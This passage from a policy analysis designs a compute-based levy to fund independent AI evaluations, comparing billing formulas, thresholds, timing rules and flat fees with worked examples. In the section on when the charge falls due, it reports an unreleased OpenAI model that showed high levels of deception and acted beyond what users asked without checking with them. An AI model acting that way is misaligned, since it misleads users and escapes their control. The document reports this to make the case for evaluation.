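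If all five developers used five times as much training compute and the budget stayed fixed, their proportional and square-root bills would stay the same. Under the logarithmic formula, Ash's bill would rise from $11.8 million to $14.2 million and Oak's would fall from $29.2 million to $26.5 million. With further growth, the logarithmic bills would keep moving towards equal shares unless the law regularly raised the 10^25 reference point.

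### Comparing the levy with the cost of training

An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so one unit takes about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour costs about $140 million, so a levy of $2.1 million per unit would add 1.5%.

Two dollars an hour is now too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A year after the October low, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found a median advertised price of $3.53, well above what customers in its transaction index were paying. The most recent figure is $2.95 on 28 November, from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

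At $2.95 an hour, a unit costs about $207 million and the levy adds 1.0%. Across all the prices above, from $1.70 to $3.53, it adds between 0.8% and 1.7%. Developers that own their chips, have long contracts or use newer chips will have different costs. Nvidia's newer B200 costs 3.2 times as much per hour as an H100, so the B200 saves money only if it does more than 3.2 times the work per hour.

The other formulas weigh much more heavily on small developers. At $2.95 an hour, the bills come to these shares of what each company's training would cost:

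| Formula | Ash | Oak |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Square root | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Logarithm | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Equal | 9.7% | 0.3% |

Oak pays only two and a half times as much as Ash. That may seem fair to someone who thinks capability rises with the logarithm of compute, but it's hard to defend on the grounds of ability to pay, since Ash pays 12 times as large a share of its training costs as Oak does.

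Rental prices also show one advantage of charging by operations instead of by spending on compute. The hourly price of the H200, another Nvidia chip, rose by 14.7% in the week to 28 November. Under a levy on spending at market prices, a developer would have owed more for the same training run at the end of that week than at the beginning, even though the number of operations was the same.

Over several years, a levy with a fixed price per operation would add a growing percentage to the cost of training. Epoch AI finds that the cost of frontier training runs grows about 3.5-fold a year and their compute fivefold, so each operation gets about 30% cheaper every year. If that continued, a levy that adds 1.0% today would add 2.9% in three years and 6% in five. But H100 prices have risen over the past year, against this trend, so the percentage might not grow steadily.

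### When the charge falls due

A levy needs a rule for when developers owe the money. Payment could be due at release, which is public and comes when the company is about to start earning money from the model. But this rule would miss any models that need a lot of testing and are never released.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but decided not to. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and that the model was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. A charge on release would have raised nothing from this model, even though outside evaluators would very much want to examine a model that fails its developer's own safety tests.

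Avoiding the charge is unlikely to persuade a company to hold back a dangerous model, because the saving is small compared with the cost of training. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute GPT-6.1 Astra took, but suppose a model took 10 units. Shelving it would save $21 million at the fixed price, about 1% of the $2.1 billion it would cost to train at current rental prices. A company that kept the model and used it internally would save the same amount.

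Internal use is becoming more important. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some people there are discussing whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

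OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, and the company paused access. If a levy were charged only at release, evaluators would need other funding to test models like this before then.

Charging at the start of training would bring the money in early. Erben and colleagues similarly favour early notice, because a regulator can do little to prevent harm once training is over. But companies change their plans. If Oak paid for a run and then paused it, the fund would have to give some of the money back. Otherwise, Oak would save nothing on its levy by stopping early.

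Charging at the end would be more accurate, but the money would arrive months later, and some training may have no clear end. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model instead of finishing one run and starting another. For their notification rule, they suggest counting from when a developer commits to training that it expects to exceed the threshold within a set period. That works for a notice but doesn't give a final number of operations to bill.

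The simplest solution is to bill developers every quarter for the operations they have performed, as an electricity company bills for power, instead of tying the bill to a single event. If a developer used 6 units evenly from October to March, it would owe for 3 in each calendar year. A paused run would add nothing further to the bill. Developers would owe the same amount for a released model, a shelved model and a model for internal use if all three took the same compute.

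Quarterly billing is easiest with a fixed price. With a fixed budget, the fund could still collect quarterly figures and use the year's total to set the next year's shares. Either way, developers might object to paying for training that produced nothing to evaluate. The counting rule should settle whether such training is charged, but exempting it would bring back the incentive to relabel successful work as failed.

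New York's assessment doesn't depend on release either. Under the N.Y. General Business Law, a large developer is liable if it develops or operates a frontier model in the state.

### The jump at a threshold

Some of these formulas would be ruinous for very small developers. Suppose a university trained a model with 10^24 operations, or 0.01 units, for about $2.1 million. If it joined the other five under the square-root formula, it would owe about $750,000, more than a third of its training cost. Under equal shares, it would owe $16.7 million. A proportional bill would be only about $21,000, but collecting and checking it might be more trouble than it was worth.

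A coverage threshold would exempt such developers, but it can create a jump in what a developer owes. Suppose only developers with more than 1 unit have to pay, but they pay for all their operations. Ash would owe nothing with exactly 1 unit and about $2.1 million with 1.01 units. The extra 0.01 units would also cost about $2.1 million to perform, so the levy would double the cost of adding them. Under equal shares, the jump would be $20 million.

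The law can remove the jump by charging only for the excess over the threshold:

charge = rate × (units − 1), or zero for developers with 1 unit or less

This is how a tax-free allowance works in many income taxes. Ash would owe only about $23,000 for using 1.01 units. Because the fund still has to raise $100 million, the rate rises from $2.1 million to $2.3 million per unit. The table compares the bills, in millions of dollars:

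| Developer | No threshold | Full charge above 1 unit | Excess only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Birch | 4.2 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Cedar | 10.4 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Elm | 20.8 | 21.3 | 20.9 |
| Oak | 62.5 | 63.8 | 67.4 |

Charging only for compute above the allowance, instead of for all compute, helps Birch the most, and Oak alone makes up the difference. Each corporate group would have to share a single allowance; otherwise Oak could split its training among 30 subsidiaries with 1 unit each and pay nothing.

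Charging only for compute above the threshold works less well with the other formulas. The square root rises steeply just above zero, so a developer slightly over the threshold would still get a large bill. Equal shares don't depend on compute, so there is no excess to charge for and the bill still jumps at the threshold.

### A flat fee plus a share of the rest

Some evaluation costs come from examining a particular model, and others from tests that evaluators use on many models. A mixed formula could treat them separately. Each developer would pay a flat fee for every model that the fund evaluates, and the fund would divide the rest of its budget by compute:

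bill = fee × models evaluated + developer's share of compute × rest of the budget

Suppose the fee is $3 million and the fund evaluates 12 models in a year. The fees raise $36 million, leaving $64 million to divide among 48 units, or about $1.3 million per unit. In millions of dollars, the bills are:

| Developer | Models evaluated | Flat fees | Compute part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1 | 3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
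| Birch | 1 | 3 | 2.7 | 5.7 |
| Cedar | 2 | 6 | 6.7 | 12.7 |
| Elm | 3 | 9 | 13.3 | 22.3 |
| Oak | 5 | 15 | 40.0 | 55.0 |

The formula makes developers pay for at least some of the work they cause. A developer that released a second product with different safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, could owe a second fee without doing more training. It would also owe the fee for a shelved or internal model that the fund had tested. Errors in the operation count would matter less, because underreporting by 6.9 units would save Oak $4.0 million instead of $6.3 million.

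The main drawback is that the law would again have to define a model, which a charge on a firm's total compute avoids. Developers would have a reason to present two models as one, though not always a strong reason. If Oak got its five models counted as four, it would avoid a $3 million fee, but the fund would raise that money through the compute part, most of which Oak pays, so Oak would save only $1.1 million. Cedar pays a smaller share of the compute part, so it would save $2.7 million by having its two models counted as one.

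A fee per evaluation could also discourage companies from having their models tested, so the fund would have to choose the models itself. A fixed budget would give the fund less incentive to evaluate more models for the revenue, because doing so would change who pays but not the total collected.

The fee could still be too high for small, specialised models. A biology model trained with 10^24 operations would cost about $2.1 million to train and $3 million to evaluate. The fund could waive the fee below a certain size and recover the cost through the compute part, so that large developers would pay to test small models that might be dangerous. They would probably object, and their objection would be reasonable if the levy was meant to make each developer pay for the work it causes.

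Whether $3 million is the right fee depends on the cost of an evaluation, which evaluators rarely publish. The fund could start with a rough figure, have its staff record their hours and computing costs for each model, and adjust the fee after a year or two. Irwin and colleagues also welcome proposals to combine taxes on operations and tokens. Adding tokens to an evaluation levy would make companies with many users pay more, but the fund would have to verify two counts instead of one.
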